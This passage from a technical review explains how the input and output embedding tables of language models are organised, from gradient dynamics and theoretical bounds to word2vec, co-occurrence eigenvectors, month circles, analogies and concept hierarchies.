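where $1_{\mu=\nu}$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The correct token's embedding moves towards the hidden state. The others move away from it, in proportion to the probability that the model gave them. Averaged over the corpus, the movement is

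$$\frac{du_\mu}{dt}=\sum_X P(X)\big[P(\mu\mid X)-p(\mu\mid X)\big]\,g(X).$$

This has the same form as the update for an input embedding, with preceding texts in place of following tokens. But it can reflect more distant context, because a hidden state can depend on everything before it. For example, the output embedding of "fish" can reflect a "pond" ten words earlier.

At the start of training, the model gives each of the $V$ tokens a probability of about $1/V$, so by the formula the push on $u_\mu$ is the frequency of $\mu$ times the average hidden state before $\mu$, minus $1/V$ times the average hidden state over all positions. For a token that appears once in a million positions, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the second coefficient is 20 times the first. Unless the hidden states average out to zero, the output embeddings of rare tokens all start by moving in nearly the same direction,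 whether or not the tokens are related. If a token never appears in the training text, its output embedding gets only this shared push, and its input embedding gets no gradient.

### Distances between embeddings and distances between contexts

If output embeddings reflect the preceding text, tokens that appear in similar contexts should have similar output embeddings. The statistician Shulei Wang proves a version of this in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*. The paper calls these vectors token embeddings, but in its theory they are output embeddings, because the model compares them with the final hidden state.

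The argument starts from Bayes' rule, $P(X\mid\nu)=P(\nu\mid X)\,P(X)/P(\nu)$. By this rule, a model that gives the right probability for each token after each context also gives the right distribution of contexts for each token, although it was not trained to do so.

Wang compares two of these distributions with the Hellinger distance $H$:

$$H^2=1-\sum_X\sqrt{P(X\mid\alpha)\,P(X\mid\beta)} .$$

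$H$ is 0 when two tokens appear in the same contexts equally often and 1 when they share no contexts. If $\alpha$ follows contexts 1 and 2 half the time each, and $\beta$ follows contexts 2 and 3 half the time each, the sum is ½ and $H$ is about 0.71.

For the context distributions that a softmax model implies, the sum depends on the two embeddings in a simple way. It equals

$$\exp\Big[A\Big(\frac{u_\alpha+u_\beta}{2}\Big)-\frac{A(u_\alpha)+A(u_\beta)}{2}\Big],$$

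where $A(u)$ is the logarithm of the constant that makes the context probabilities for embedding $u$ add up to 1. The function $A$ curves upwards, so its value at the midpoint is below the average of its values at the ends. The further apart the embeddings are, the larger this gap and the smaller the overlap between the contexts. The curvature of $A$ in a given direction is the variance of the hidden states in that direction.

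Suppose the curvature always lies between $b^2$ and $B^2$. Let $D$ be the distance between the two embeddings, $p$ the frequency of the rarer token and $\varepsilon$ the model's average prediction error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true next-token distribution and the predicted one. Wang's Theorem 1 then says, up to a floor of zero on the left-hand side, that

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-b^2D^2/8}}-\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p}}\;\le\;H\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-B^2D^2/8}}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p}} .$$

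With no prediction error, two tokens have the same output embedding exactly when they appear in the same contexts with the same relative frequencies.

If we double the first entry of every output embedding and halve the first entry of every hidden state, all the scores stay the same, but the distances between embeddings change. Wang points out that the theorem holds for both versions, with different constants $b$ and $B$. So the prediction task alone doesn't fix the distances in an embedding table, and if the hidden states hardly vary in some direction, a large distance in that direction may mean little. Wang suggests that building the network from repeated blocks favours versions with better-behaved distances.

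### What the bound says about rare tokens

The error term $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$ makes the theorem useful only for very common tokens. For a prediction error of 0.001 and a token that makes up 0.00001 of the text, the term is $\sqrt{100}=10$. Since $H$ is never more than 1, the resulting range of −10 to 11 adds no information about it.

With the same prediction error of 0.001, a token has to make up more than a thousandth of the text for the term to fall below 1, and a tenth of the text for it to fall to 0.1. Hardly any token is that common. In a vocabulary of 50,000, the average frequency is 0.00002, so the bound is uninformative for a token of average frequency unless the prediction error is below 0.00002. Even 0.001 is optimistic, because the training loss equals this error plus a constant, and the losses of language models of different sizes usually differ by much more than 0.001. At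 least the weaker of two such models must therefore have a larger error.

The reason is that $\varepsilon$ is an average over all positions, so a model can be badly wrong about the contexts of a rare token without changing the average much. The theorem has to cover the worst case, in which the two tokens being compared account for all of the error. If the model were equally wrong about the contexts of every token, the same proof would give a correction of at most 0.045 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, however rare the tokens were. The real case is presumably in between, because a model sees few examples of a rare token and tends to be worse at predicting it. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for rare tokens, as Wang acknowledges, but this isn't evidence that their embeddings are disorganised.

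Wang also ran a simulation with an artificial language small enough for every context distribution to be computed exactly. It has 48 tokens in 16 groups of three. The tokens in a group appear in the same contexts but at different frequencies, and each token depends on the previous three and their order. Wang trained small transformers with vectors of 16 numbers on 500,000 examples and compared the distances between the groups' average embeddings with the Hellinger distances between their context distributions. Over all 120 pairs, the Spearman correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean the two distances put the pairs in the same order. The match improved as the prediction error fell during training.

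The theorem doesn't explain this result. The lowest prediction error of any network in the simulation was 0.074, and the average token has a frequency of 1/48, so the error term is about 1.9 and the bound guarantees nothing here either. The embeddings were much better organised than the theorem can guarantee, which supports the general idea but doesn't show whether the bound describes what happened. The simulated models also had tied embeddings, so we can't attribute the pattern to the output role alone.

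### Which words can follow which contexts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the output table more specifically. They start from a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries.

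Ignoring how often each word follows a context is reasonable if training continues for a very long time. A word that never follows a context should get a probability of zero there, but a softmax can only reach zero if the gap between that word's score and the others becomes infinite. The gap between the scores of possible and impossible words therefore keeps growing. The score differences among possible words stay finite, because they only have to match the logarithms of the words' relative frequencies. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, shows that the growing part of the scores eventually dominates the finite part, and that both can be computed from the training data without training a model.

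In the limit, the growing part determines the directions of the output embeddings and the hidden states. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the centred matrix to approximate it, a step that is proved only in symmetric cases and otherwise supported only by experiments. They then apply a singular value decomposition. Like principal component analysis, this finds the most important pattern first, but it pairs each pattern over the words with a matching one over the contexts. They call each pair a concept, and its singular value measures its importance.

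The four sentences about cats and dogs from the previous section are enough to try this. Leaving out the start of the sentence, there are three contexts:

| Word | After "the" | After "the cat" | After "the dog" | First concept | Second concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| dog | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| ran | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.53 | 0.13 |
| slept | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.53 | 0.13 |
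| the | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 | −0.88 |

The first concept separates the nouns from the verbs, and the second separates "the" from everything else. A word's output embedding combines its values on the two concepts, so "cat" and "dog" get the same embedding, as do "ran" and "slept".

Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate the idea with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". In these sentences, the first concept separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals.

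The singular values also predict the order in which concepts are learned. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove that, with a squared-error loss and small starting values, a concept appears after a time inversely proportional to its singular value. In the example above, the values are 1.76 and 0.72, so the second concept should take about 2.4 times as long as the first. They don't prove this for the usual loss, but they observed a similar order with it in a two-layer transformer, which could tell animals from plants by epoch 20 but learned finer categories, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

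For more natural text, they took 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens from each of two corpora, one of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles. Most single concepts made no sense to a human reader. But when they grouped words by whether each of the first five to seven concepts was positive or negative, they found groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Because these groups come from the matrix and not from a trained model, they show that the data contain this information.

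They also decomposed the output table of a real model, GPT-2, in the same way and again found recognisable groups. But building the matrix for GPT-2's training text would have taken too much computation, so the experiment shows that the table is organised but does not show whether it matches the matrix. GPT-2 also uses the same table for its input embeddings.

### The network that the theory leaves out

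The derivation treats the hidden state of each context as a vector that training can set freely. This assumption comes from research on neural collapse, a regular arrangement that the vectors of image classifiers approach late in training. It makes the mathematics manageable but removes the network, including the input embeddings, from the theory, so we can't infer anything from the results about a separate input table.

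Free hidden states also cause a problem with long contexts. Most passages of a hundred words occur only once in a corpus, so only one word ever follows them. In a matrix of only such contexts, no two words share a column, and the similarity between two rows depends only on how common the words are. "Cat" would be no closer to "dog" than to an equally common unrelated word. A real network avoids this by giving similar hidden states to similar passages, so the organisation of its output table must come partly from how it groups contexts, which the theory doesn't describe. Zhao and Thrampoulidis used short, frequent contexts, where many words share columns.

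The theory also assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. GPT-2 does not meet this assumption, since it has about 50,000 tokens and its vectors have 768 dimensions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis list this assumption among the open problems, along with the assumption that training lasts long enough.

The length of training explains an apparent conflict with Wang's result. Suppose "ran" follows "the cat" 99 times in 100 and "slept" follows it once, while after "the dog" the proportions are reversed. If both contexts are equally common, the Hellinger distance between the contexts of "ran" and "slept" is 0.89, so in Wang's account the two words should have clearly different embeddings. But the table above would be the same, because both words still follow both contexts, so in the limit their embeddings should point in the same direction. Both results can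 hold because the difference in scores that corresponds to the 99-to-1 ratio stays fixed while the other scores grow, making it a shrinking part of the whole. Large language models stop training long before this limit, so their output embeddings probably still reflect how often words follow a context and not only whether they can.

### Two tables in one model

Untied models have separate input and output embedding tables, so each token has two vectors that can be compared directly. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, calculated the cosine between these vectors in several untied models and found that they are largely orthogonal. Lopardo and colleagues report average cosines of 0.012 for OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 for Pythia-2.8B.

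One reason not to expect high cosines between a token's input and output embeddings is that their dot product is the direct path's score for the same token appearing twice in a row. Repeats such as "ran ran" are rare, so there is no reason for training to make that score large.

The two tables could still be organised in the same way even if the cosine is near zero. Applying the same random rotation to every vector in a table would leave each token's old and new vectors nearly at right angles, but it wouldn't change the distances between tokens. So we have to rotate one table to match the other as closely as possible before comparing them, or compare which tokens are close together in each.

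Lopardo and colleagues calculated both the average cosine after fitting the best linear map from one table to the other and the share of each token's ten nearest neighbours that two tables have in common. They also compared the untied tables with the single table of a similar tied model. They paired OLMo-1B-0724 with the earlier, tied OLMo-1B; Pythia-2.8B with the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B; and Qwen3-8B with the tied Qwen3-4B. The two Qwen3 models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so only the neighbour overlap is available for comparing them.

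| Tables compared | Cosine, OLMo | Cosine, Pythia and GPT-Neo | Shared neighbours, OLMo | Shared neighbours, Pythia and GPT-Neo | Shared neighbours, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input, untied output | 0.574 | 0.518 | 45.5% | 61.1% | 36.6% |
| Untied output, tied | 0.719 | 0.637 | 73.3% | 40.8% | 71.0% |
| Untied input, tied | 0.525 | 0.507 | 49.6% | 37.2% | 36.6% |

A linear map has millions of adjustable numbers, so it can partly align even unrelated tables. For two random tables with 50,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers, the best map would give a cosine of about 0.2. The OLMo figures are well above that. A pure rotation is a stricter test because it preserves all distances. It brought the input and output tables to a cosine of 0.440 in OLMo and 0.456 in Pythia.

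In the three untied models, about four to six of a token's ten nearest neighbours are the same in the input and output tables. Two random tables would share almost none, so the input and output tables have a good deal of structure in common, even though each token's two vectors are nearly at right angles.

We would expect this from ordinary language. Words with similar successors usually have similar predecessors, because both depend on the part of speech and the topic. Some pairs, like "Angeles" and "Francisco", have similar successors but different predecessors.

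### One table for both ends

Training updates a tied table through both its input and output roles. The tied table resembles an untied model's output table more than its input table, clearly so for OLMo and Qwen3 but only slightly when comparing neighbours in Pythia and GPT-Neo. Pythia and GPT-Neo also differ in other ways, and Pythia's input and output tables share more neighbours with each other than either shares with GPT-Neo's table.

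Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the size of the gradients. Even in untied models, the output table changes faster than the input table. After 20,000 steps in OLMo-1B-0724, the cosine between the vectors and their random starting values had fallen to about 0.56 for the output table, but only to 0.87 for the input table. The input table also moves far from its starting values eventually. By the end of training in Pythia-1B, the cosine was 0.21 for the output table and 0.32 for the input table.

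They then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and measured the gradients from the input and output sides separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70 percent of the total gradient size. This may be partly because every position contributes a gradient to every output embedding, but only to the input embeddings of tokens that appear in the text.

To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained another tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and the similarity to the untied output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, and they come from one run each. If the original shares were 70 and 30 percent, multiplying the smaller one by five would make the input share the larger. The tied table was still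 much more similar to the output table, so gradient size probably isn't the whole explanation.

The comparison may also understate the effect. After 10,000 steps, the untied input table still consisted largely of its random starting values, which a separately trained model would not be expected to resemble. The similarity to the input table could not have risen much, whatever happened to the gradients. A comparison at the end of training would be more informative.

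### What tying costs the early layers

With a tied table, the direct path also can't distinguish the order of two tokens. It gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because both scores are the dot product of the same two vectors. It also gives each token a positive score for following itself. The layers have to correct both problems before the model can make good predictions.

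Lopardo and colleagues looked for such a drawback with the tuned lens, a method for reading a prediction from the residual stream before the final layer. For each layer, it trains a linear map plus a constant that turns the vector there into one the output table can score. They used KL divergence to measure how far this prediction was from the model's final one. At the input layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo model and 7.0 for the untied one. It was 17 for GPT-Neo, which is tied, and 7 for Pythia, which is untied. For the Qwen3 models, it was 25 with tying and 12 without. The differences narrowed in later layers.

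The highest of these figures are hard to interpret. A prediction that gave every token the same probability would score at most 15.6 bits with GPT-Neo's vocabulary and about 17.2 with Qwen3's, using the tuned lens's usual direction of KL divergence. A lens that does worse than this has probably not finished training, so the GPT-Neo and Qwen3 comparisons may partly measure how hard the map is to train. The OLMo figures don't have this problem, and they suggest that a tied embedding gives a linear map less useful information for predicting the next token. That would make sense if the table mainly records what comes before each token.

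Lopardo and colleagues caution that later layers may compensate for the difference. Their gradient scaling did not consistently improve benchmark results. They cite an earlier experiment with multilingual models, where using separate tables raised the average score only from 62.3 to 62.7 percent. Tying remains attractive for small models because the two tables hold 73 percent of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9 percent in Pythia-2.8B.

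Tied tables also differ in how similar their embeddings are to one another. Guha took the average cosine between pairs of input embeddings in each of several dozen models and added two standard deviations. For random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the result would be 0.03. Most models were either below 0.1 or above 0.2, and nearly all of those above 0.2 have tied embeddings. Models in the same family can fall into different groups, such as Qwen3-4B at 0.21 and Qwen3-8B at 0.06. There are exceptions in both directions, including Gemma 3 27B, which is tied but has a value of 0.07. Tied models also tend to be smaller, so size may explain some of the difference.

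Guha suggests that vectors are harder to keep apart when one table serves as both the input and output embeddings. The shared push on rare tokens is a more specific possible explanation, because it affects only output embeddings and would move thousands of unrelated tokens in the same direction. In a tied model, the input embeddings would have that offset too.

### Which findings carry over

The theories of Wang and of Zhao and Thrampoulidis relate output embeddings to the text that comes before a token. They may also apply to a tied table, since it resembles an output table, but they don't show that a separate input table reflects preceding text. The direct-path result of Yao and colleagues applies less clearly to a tied table, where following tokens influence the embeddings less than the output side does.

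Findings about broad groups of tokens, such as verbs or months, are the most likely to hold for both tables, because words in each group share both predecessors and successors. Lists of nearest neighbours are less reliable, because the two tables share only about four to six of every ten neighbours. The average similarity between tokens shouldn't be carried over from a tied model to an untied input table. Neither should the direction of a single vector, because a token's input and output embeddings are nearly at right angles.

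The evidence lacks a test on pairs of tokens that are alike in what precedes them or in what follows them, but not both. In an untied model, "Angeles" and "Francisco" should be closer in the input table than in the output table, and "a" and "an" should be closer in the output table. Measuring many such pairs would show how far the input table specialises in what follows a token and the output table in what precedes it. Comparisons of whole tables can't separate this specialisation from the structure the tables share.

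## How much of the geometry follows from word co-occurrence alone?

The input and output tables of a language model share much of their structure, although the input table mainly reflects what follows a token and the output table what precedes it. A statistic that ignores which word comes first might therefore explain a good part of both. The simplest such statistic is how often two words appear near each other. According to the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954, these counts are enough to discover how words relate in meaning.

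Word2vec, an algorithm that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, applies the hypothesis. It has no layers and learns only two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. In skip-gram with negative sampling, one version of the algorithm, training takes two words that appear close together and raises the dot product of the first word's main vector and the second word's neighbour vector. For every real neighbour, it also draws $k$ random words and lowers the dot product of the first word's main vector with each of their neighbour vectors.

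### The table behind word2vec

Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of all nearby pairs that consist of the words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the overall share of word $i$. If words appeared independently of each other, the pair would have a share of $P_iP_j$. When the dot product for the pair is $x$, its part of the average loss is

$$P_{ij}\log(1+e^{-x})+k\,P_iP_j\log(1+e^{x}).$$

The first term falls as $x$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where $e^x=P_{ij}/(kP_iP_j)$, so the best dot product is

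$$x=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}-\log k .$$

The first part of this expression is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is positive if they appear together more often than chance would predict and negative if less often. Suppose "ski" has a share of 0.0001 and "December" a share of 0.0002. By chance, 2 in every 100 million pairs would be these two words. If the corpus has 10 per 100 million, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is $\log 5$, or about 1.61. With five random words per real neighbour, the best dot product is then $\log 5 - \log 5 = 0$. If "ski" and "August" appear together half as often as chance predicts, their PMI is about −0.69.

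Levy and Goldberg derived this result in 2014. It means that word2vec implicitly factorises the table of PMI values, shifted by $\log k$, into two embedding tables. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) notes that the equivalence requires vectors with enough dimensions. In practice they have far too few, so they can only approximate the shifted PMI table, and Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't determine which approximation training will produce.

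Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer this for a simplified version of word2vec. They use one table for both roles, replace the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, and give frequent pairs less weight. Training then amounts to making the dot products match, with the smallest total squared error, the matrix

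$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

For "ski" and "December", this gives 1.33. The value is close to the PMI when the PMI is near zero, but it always stays between −2 and 2, even for words that never appear together, whose PMI is minus infinity. A least-squares fit to the PMI table itself would use most of its capacity on such pairs.

The solution is built from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns one number to each word, and multiplying it by the matrix scales all these numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. An embedding with $d$ dimensions uses the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's number multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

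The embeddings acquire these eigenvectors one after another, as deep linear networks do with the patterns in their training data. If the squared size of the embeddings along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ starts at a small value $s^2$, it reaches $\lambda$ in about $(1/\lambda)\log(\lambda/s^2)$ units of time. With $s^2=0.000001$, this takes about 1.6 units for an eigenvalue of 10 and about 3.1 for an eigenvalue of 5. If training stops early, the embeddings still lack the eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues.

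Karkada and colleagues trained their simplified models on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The models learned in much the same steps as word2vec and scored about as well on standard tests. Each of the leading eigenvectors corresponded to a recognisable topic. So the simplifications seem to lose little.

When the two roles have separate tables, the co-occurrence counts alone don't determine the distances within either table, just as Wang found for output embeddings and hidden states. The distances also depend on the starting values and the course of training.

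### Why the months lie on a circle

Some groups of words co-occur so regularly that we can work out the eigenvectors of their matrix of co-occurrence statistics by hand. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with the months. They assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February have the same value as July and August. The 12 by 12 matrix is then circulant, which means that each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front.

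To see why this produces a circle, give each month an angle 30 degrees after that of the month before, and consider the pattern that assigns each month the cosine of its angle. Multiplying the matrix by this pattern adds up, for a month at angle $\theta$, the values of all twelve months, weighted by their co-occurrence with it. The months at angles $\theta-\delta$ and $\theta+\delta$ have the same weight, and

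$$\cos(\theta-\delta)+\cos(\theta+\delta)=2\cos\delta\,\cos\theta .$$

Each such pair contributes $\cos\theta$ times a factor that is the same for every month. The total is therefore the cosine pattern times a constant, so the cosine pattern is an eigenvector. The sine pattern is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Waves with two, three or more cycles per year are eigenvectors too.

Suppose the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The eigenvalue is then 1.98 for waves with one cycle per year, 0.98 for two cycles and 0.61 for three. (The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 2.95, but it gives every month the same coordinate, which disappears when we subtract the mean.) The two strongest coordinates of a month are

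$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\times1.98}{12}}\;(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)\approx 0.575\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),$$

so the twelve months lie at equal steps on a circle with a radius of 0.575. These two dimensions account for 44 percent of the variance among the months. The waves with two cycles bend the circle in further dimensions. With one of them as the height, it looks like the rim of a saddle.

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, counting neighbours up to 16 words away on each side. The months' matrix was close to circulant, and its values fell roughly exponentially with the interval between months. They then calculated vectors from the co-occurrence of 25,000 words by computing eigenvectors directly, without training a model, and the months lay on a circle. May was distorted because "may" is also a verb, so they left it out when they chose the plane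 for the plot. These results confirm that the counts have the assumed regularity, but the claim that training would find the same vectors depends on the 2025 paper.

### Years and places

Years don't wrap around as months do, so the sequence has two ends. The eigenvectors are still waves, but their frequencies are not whole numbers. The first coordinate changes in one direction from the earliest year to the latest, the second reverses direction partway through, and together they form an open curve. The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles discussing those years that the interval between two dates no longer determines how often they appear together.

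This also explains why a linear probe can read a date from such vectors although they lie on a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves with more waves. For evenly spaced words on a continuum that wraps around, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best linear probe on the first $r$ components shrinks at least about as fast as $1/r$. For places, which need two coordinates, the rate is $1/\sqrt r$. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes can recover dates and geographical coordinates from the hidden states of language models. Such a probe can succeed on vectors that contain only co-occurrence statistics, so its success alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything more about time or geography.

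For places, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence between the 48 contiguous US states falls with the distance between their centres. They computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states don't form a regular grid. The strongest eigenvectors varied slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other, and the Wikipedia vectors showed similar patterns. This comparison is looser than the one for months, because the researchers chose the decay's two parameters by eye and judged the agreement from maps.

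### Which vectors were measured in language models

The same paper's predictions also agree well with vectors from Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. These vectors came from the residual stream after one of the model's layers, at the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Because they are contextual representations, the match is not evidence about the embedding table.

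The embedding table can't be the source of the curve for years, because Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits and so has no row for 1776. The layers must put the year together from four tokens. The vectors still show traces of this splitting, as years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, are more alike than the theory predicts. Some state names also have two tokens. The strongest component among the state vectors only separated these names from the others, and the researchers omitted it from their maps. They also used another model, EmbeddingGemma, to compare the states, but it returns one vector for a whole sentence, so this doesn't test an embedding table either.

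The months are single tokens, so a circle could already be present in their embedding rows. When the prompt was only the name of the month, May stayed off the circle through all the layers. With the longer prompt, it moved onto the circle as the vectors passed through the network. This shows that attention can resolve an ambiguity that remains in a fixed vector. However, even the vectors for the bare names had passed through at least one layer, which may have produced some of the structure, as Im and colleagues' results on Pythia suggest.

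### The circle without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months, such as "from March to May". They set $P_{ij}$ to $P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which turns the 12 by 12 block into zeros, and left all the other counts unchanged. This isn't quite the same as deleting the sentences, which would also remove the rest of their words. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the erased co-occurrence values.

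The information must have come from other words. "Ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August", and for "beach" it is the reverse. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, a quantity that influences the text without appearing in the counts. Here it is the time of year, $t$. Each seasonal word $i$ has a peak at $t_i$, and its probability at other times depends on the distance from the peak:

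$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big].$$

If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives $P_{ij}=P_iP_j[1+K(t_i-t_j)]$, where $K$ depends only on the interval between the times $t_i$ and $t_j$ when the words peak. If these peaks are evenly spaced, the enlarged matrix of all the seasonal words is again circulant.

The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of words that share the pattern, but erasing the month pairs changes only 144 entries. Since all entries lie between −2 and 2, this can't move any eigenvalue by more than 24, whatever the vocabulary size. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors hardly change. This argument depends on limited dimensions, because a table with as many dimensions as words could store the zeros. A table with 1,000 dimensions has to keep the patterns that many words share.

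The researchers then tried to rebuild the circle from much smaller sets of words, still without the month pairs. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, and a hundred gave a very accurate reconstruction. The words "one" to "seventeen" failed to reconstruct the circle. Randomly chosen words helped, but they left a larger error that shrank more slowly as more were added. The choice of seasonal words made success somewhat more likely, because the researchers had identified them by comparing them with the month vectors. Still, the position of "July" in these embeddings evidently reflects the many ordinary words around it, and direct mentions of other months add little.

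### Analogies from shared attributes

The best-known regularity in word2vec's embeddings is that the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives this from a model in which each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ by its own factor, which depends on whether the two words have the same value for that attribute.

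Suppose that agreement on "royal" multiplies the ratio by 1.8 and disagreement by 0.2, and that the factors for "female" are 1.5 and 0.5. The ratio of "king" with another occurrence of "king" is then $1.8\times1.5=2.7$. Its ratio with "queen" is 0.9, with "man" 0.3 and with "woman" 0.1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the analogy holds exactly:

$$\log 2.7-\log 0.3+\log 0.1=\log 0.9 .$$

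The same is true when any other word replaces "king" as the common neighbour, so whole rows of the PMI table satisfy the analogy, and therefore the embeddings do too. Without the logarithm, the left side would be 2.5 instead of 0.9. The raw ratios still give approximate analogies if the attributes have weak effects of similar strength and the embedding keeps only the leading eigenvectors. Further eigenvectors introduce products of attributes, which disrupt the additive relationship.

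Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as country and nationality or singular and plural. Vectors from the logarithms did better on the analogies than vectors from the raw ratios. Accuracy hardly fell when they erased the co-occurrence of the word pairs that make up a family. This is because, as with the months, each attribute affects a word's co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, and the erased pairs are a tiny part of that.

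These experiments cover word embeddings calculated from counts, and the paper didn't test any language models. The paper's theoretical model assumes that attributes act independently and that each word has one meaning, though some words, such as "bank", have several.

### Hierarchies, and a test on a real embedding table

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to concepts that form a tree, such as organism, animal and bird. The tree comes from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones. In Wikipedia, the average entry of $M^\star$ for two nouns falls approximately as $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps between them in the tree. This formula gives 0.57 for nouns one step apart, such as "animal" and "bird", and 0.17 for nouns two steps apart, such as "bird" and "fish".

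In a small example tree, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted decay, the largest eigenvalue of the 7 by 7 matrix is 3.47, and its eigenvector gives all the words the same sign. The next eigenvalue is 2.71, and its eigenvector gives the plant words and the animal words opposite signs. The next two eigenvalues are both 1.80, and their eigenvectors separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading splits appear in this order, from broad to fine, if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance and all the branches have the same shape.

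They tested the prediction on an actual embedding table, the output embeddings of Gemma 2B, an earlier model. Gemma 2B also uses this table for its input, though tables shared in this way tend to resemble separate output tables more than separate input tables. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root concepts. For each tree, they measured how much the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the embeddings' dot-product matrix overlapped with the space spanned by the predicted eigenvectors. The overlap was well above the level they found after shuffling the vectors among the words, and also above a stricter baseline that shuffled them only within each tree.

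They also tested hidden states from a middle layer of Gemma 2B and of Llama 3.2 1B, with a single word as the prompt. The overlap with the co-occurrence prediction was still above the baselines, but much weaker than in the embedding table. This is plausible, since a middle layer also has to help predict the next token, but they measured only one layer per model.

Park and colleagues had earlier found that the difference between the vector for a concept and the vector for its parent, such as bird minus animal, is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector. They interpreted this as useful to the model, which could then switch from bird to fish without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart calculated vectors from the theory's fitted decay curve alone and found nearly the same angles, so the pattern doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

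In the Gemma result, overlap above chance shows that co-occurrence predicts some of the embedding table's structure, but not how much. The co-occurrence counts came from Wikipedia rather than Gemma's training text. Words that are close in the tree probably also have similar words just before and after them, so next-token prediction could produce the same splits without using wider co-occurrence. Separating these explanations would require training language models on text with altered co-occurrence and comparing their embedding tables.

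### What the counts leave out

$M^\star$ is symmetric, so its value for "Los" and "Angeles" is the same whichever word comes first. Counting only the words that directly follow each word would capture the order, but it would give the bigram statistics again.

The wide window is another difference from bigram statistics. Karkada and colleagues gave neighbours less weight the further away they were, from 16 for an adjacent word down to 1 for a word 16 places away, so the word directly after a given word contributes only about 6 percent of the total weight. Co-occurrence should therefore predict groupings by topic, such as seasons and regions, better than distinctions that depend on the next word.

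Pairwise counts also miss combinations of words. For example, "mustard" may be likely near "hot" and "dog" together but unlikely near either word alone. A table of pairs can't represent such combinations separately, but the higher-order signatures of Yao and colleagues include them.

Some researchers have built word embeddings from counts of how often three words occur together. *Orthogonalized ALS* (2017) factorised a three-dimensional table of these counts, but found that vectors from pair counts did better. *Recovery Guarantees for Quadratic Tensors with Sparse Observations* (2018) counted triples of the 2,000 most frequent English words in a Wikipedia corpus of 1.5 billion words. A model that only sums products for pairs of words predicted these counts significantly better than one that multiplies a factor from each of the three words, and it gave better embeddings.

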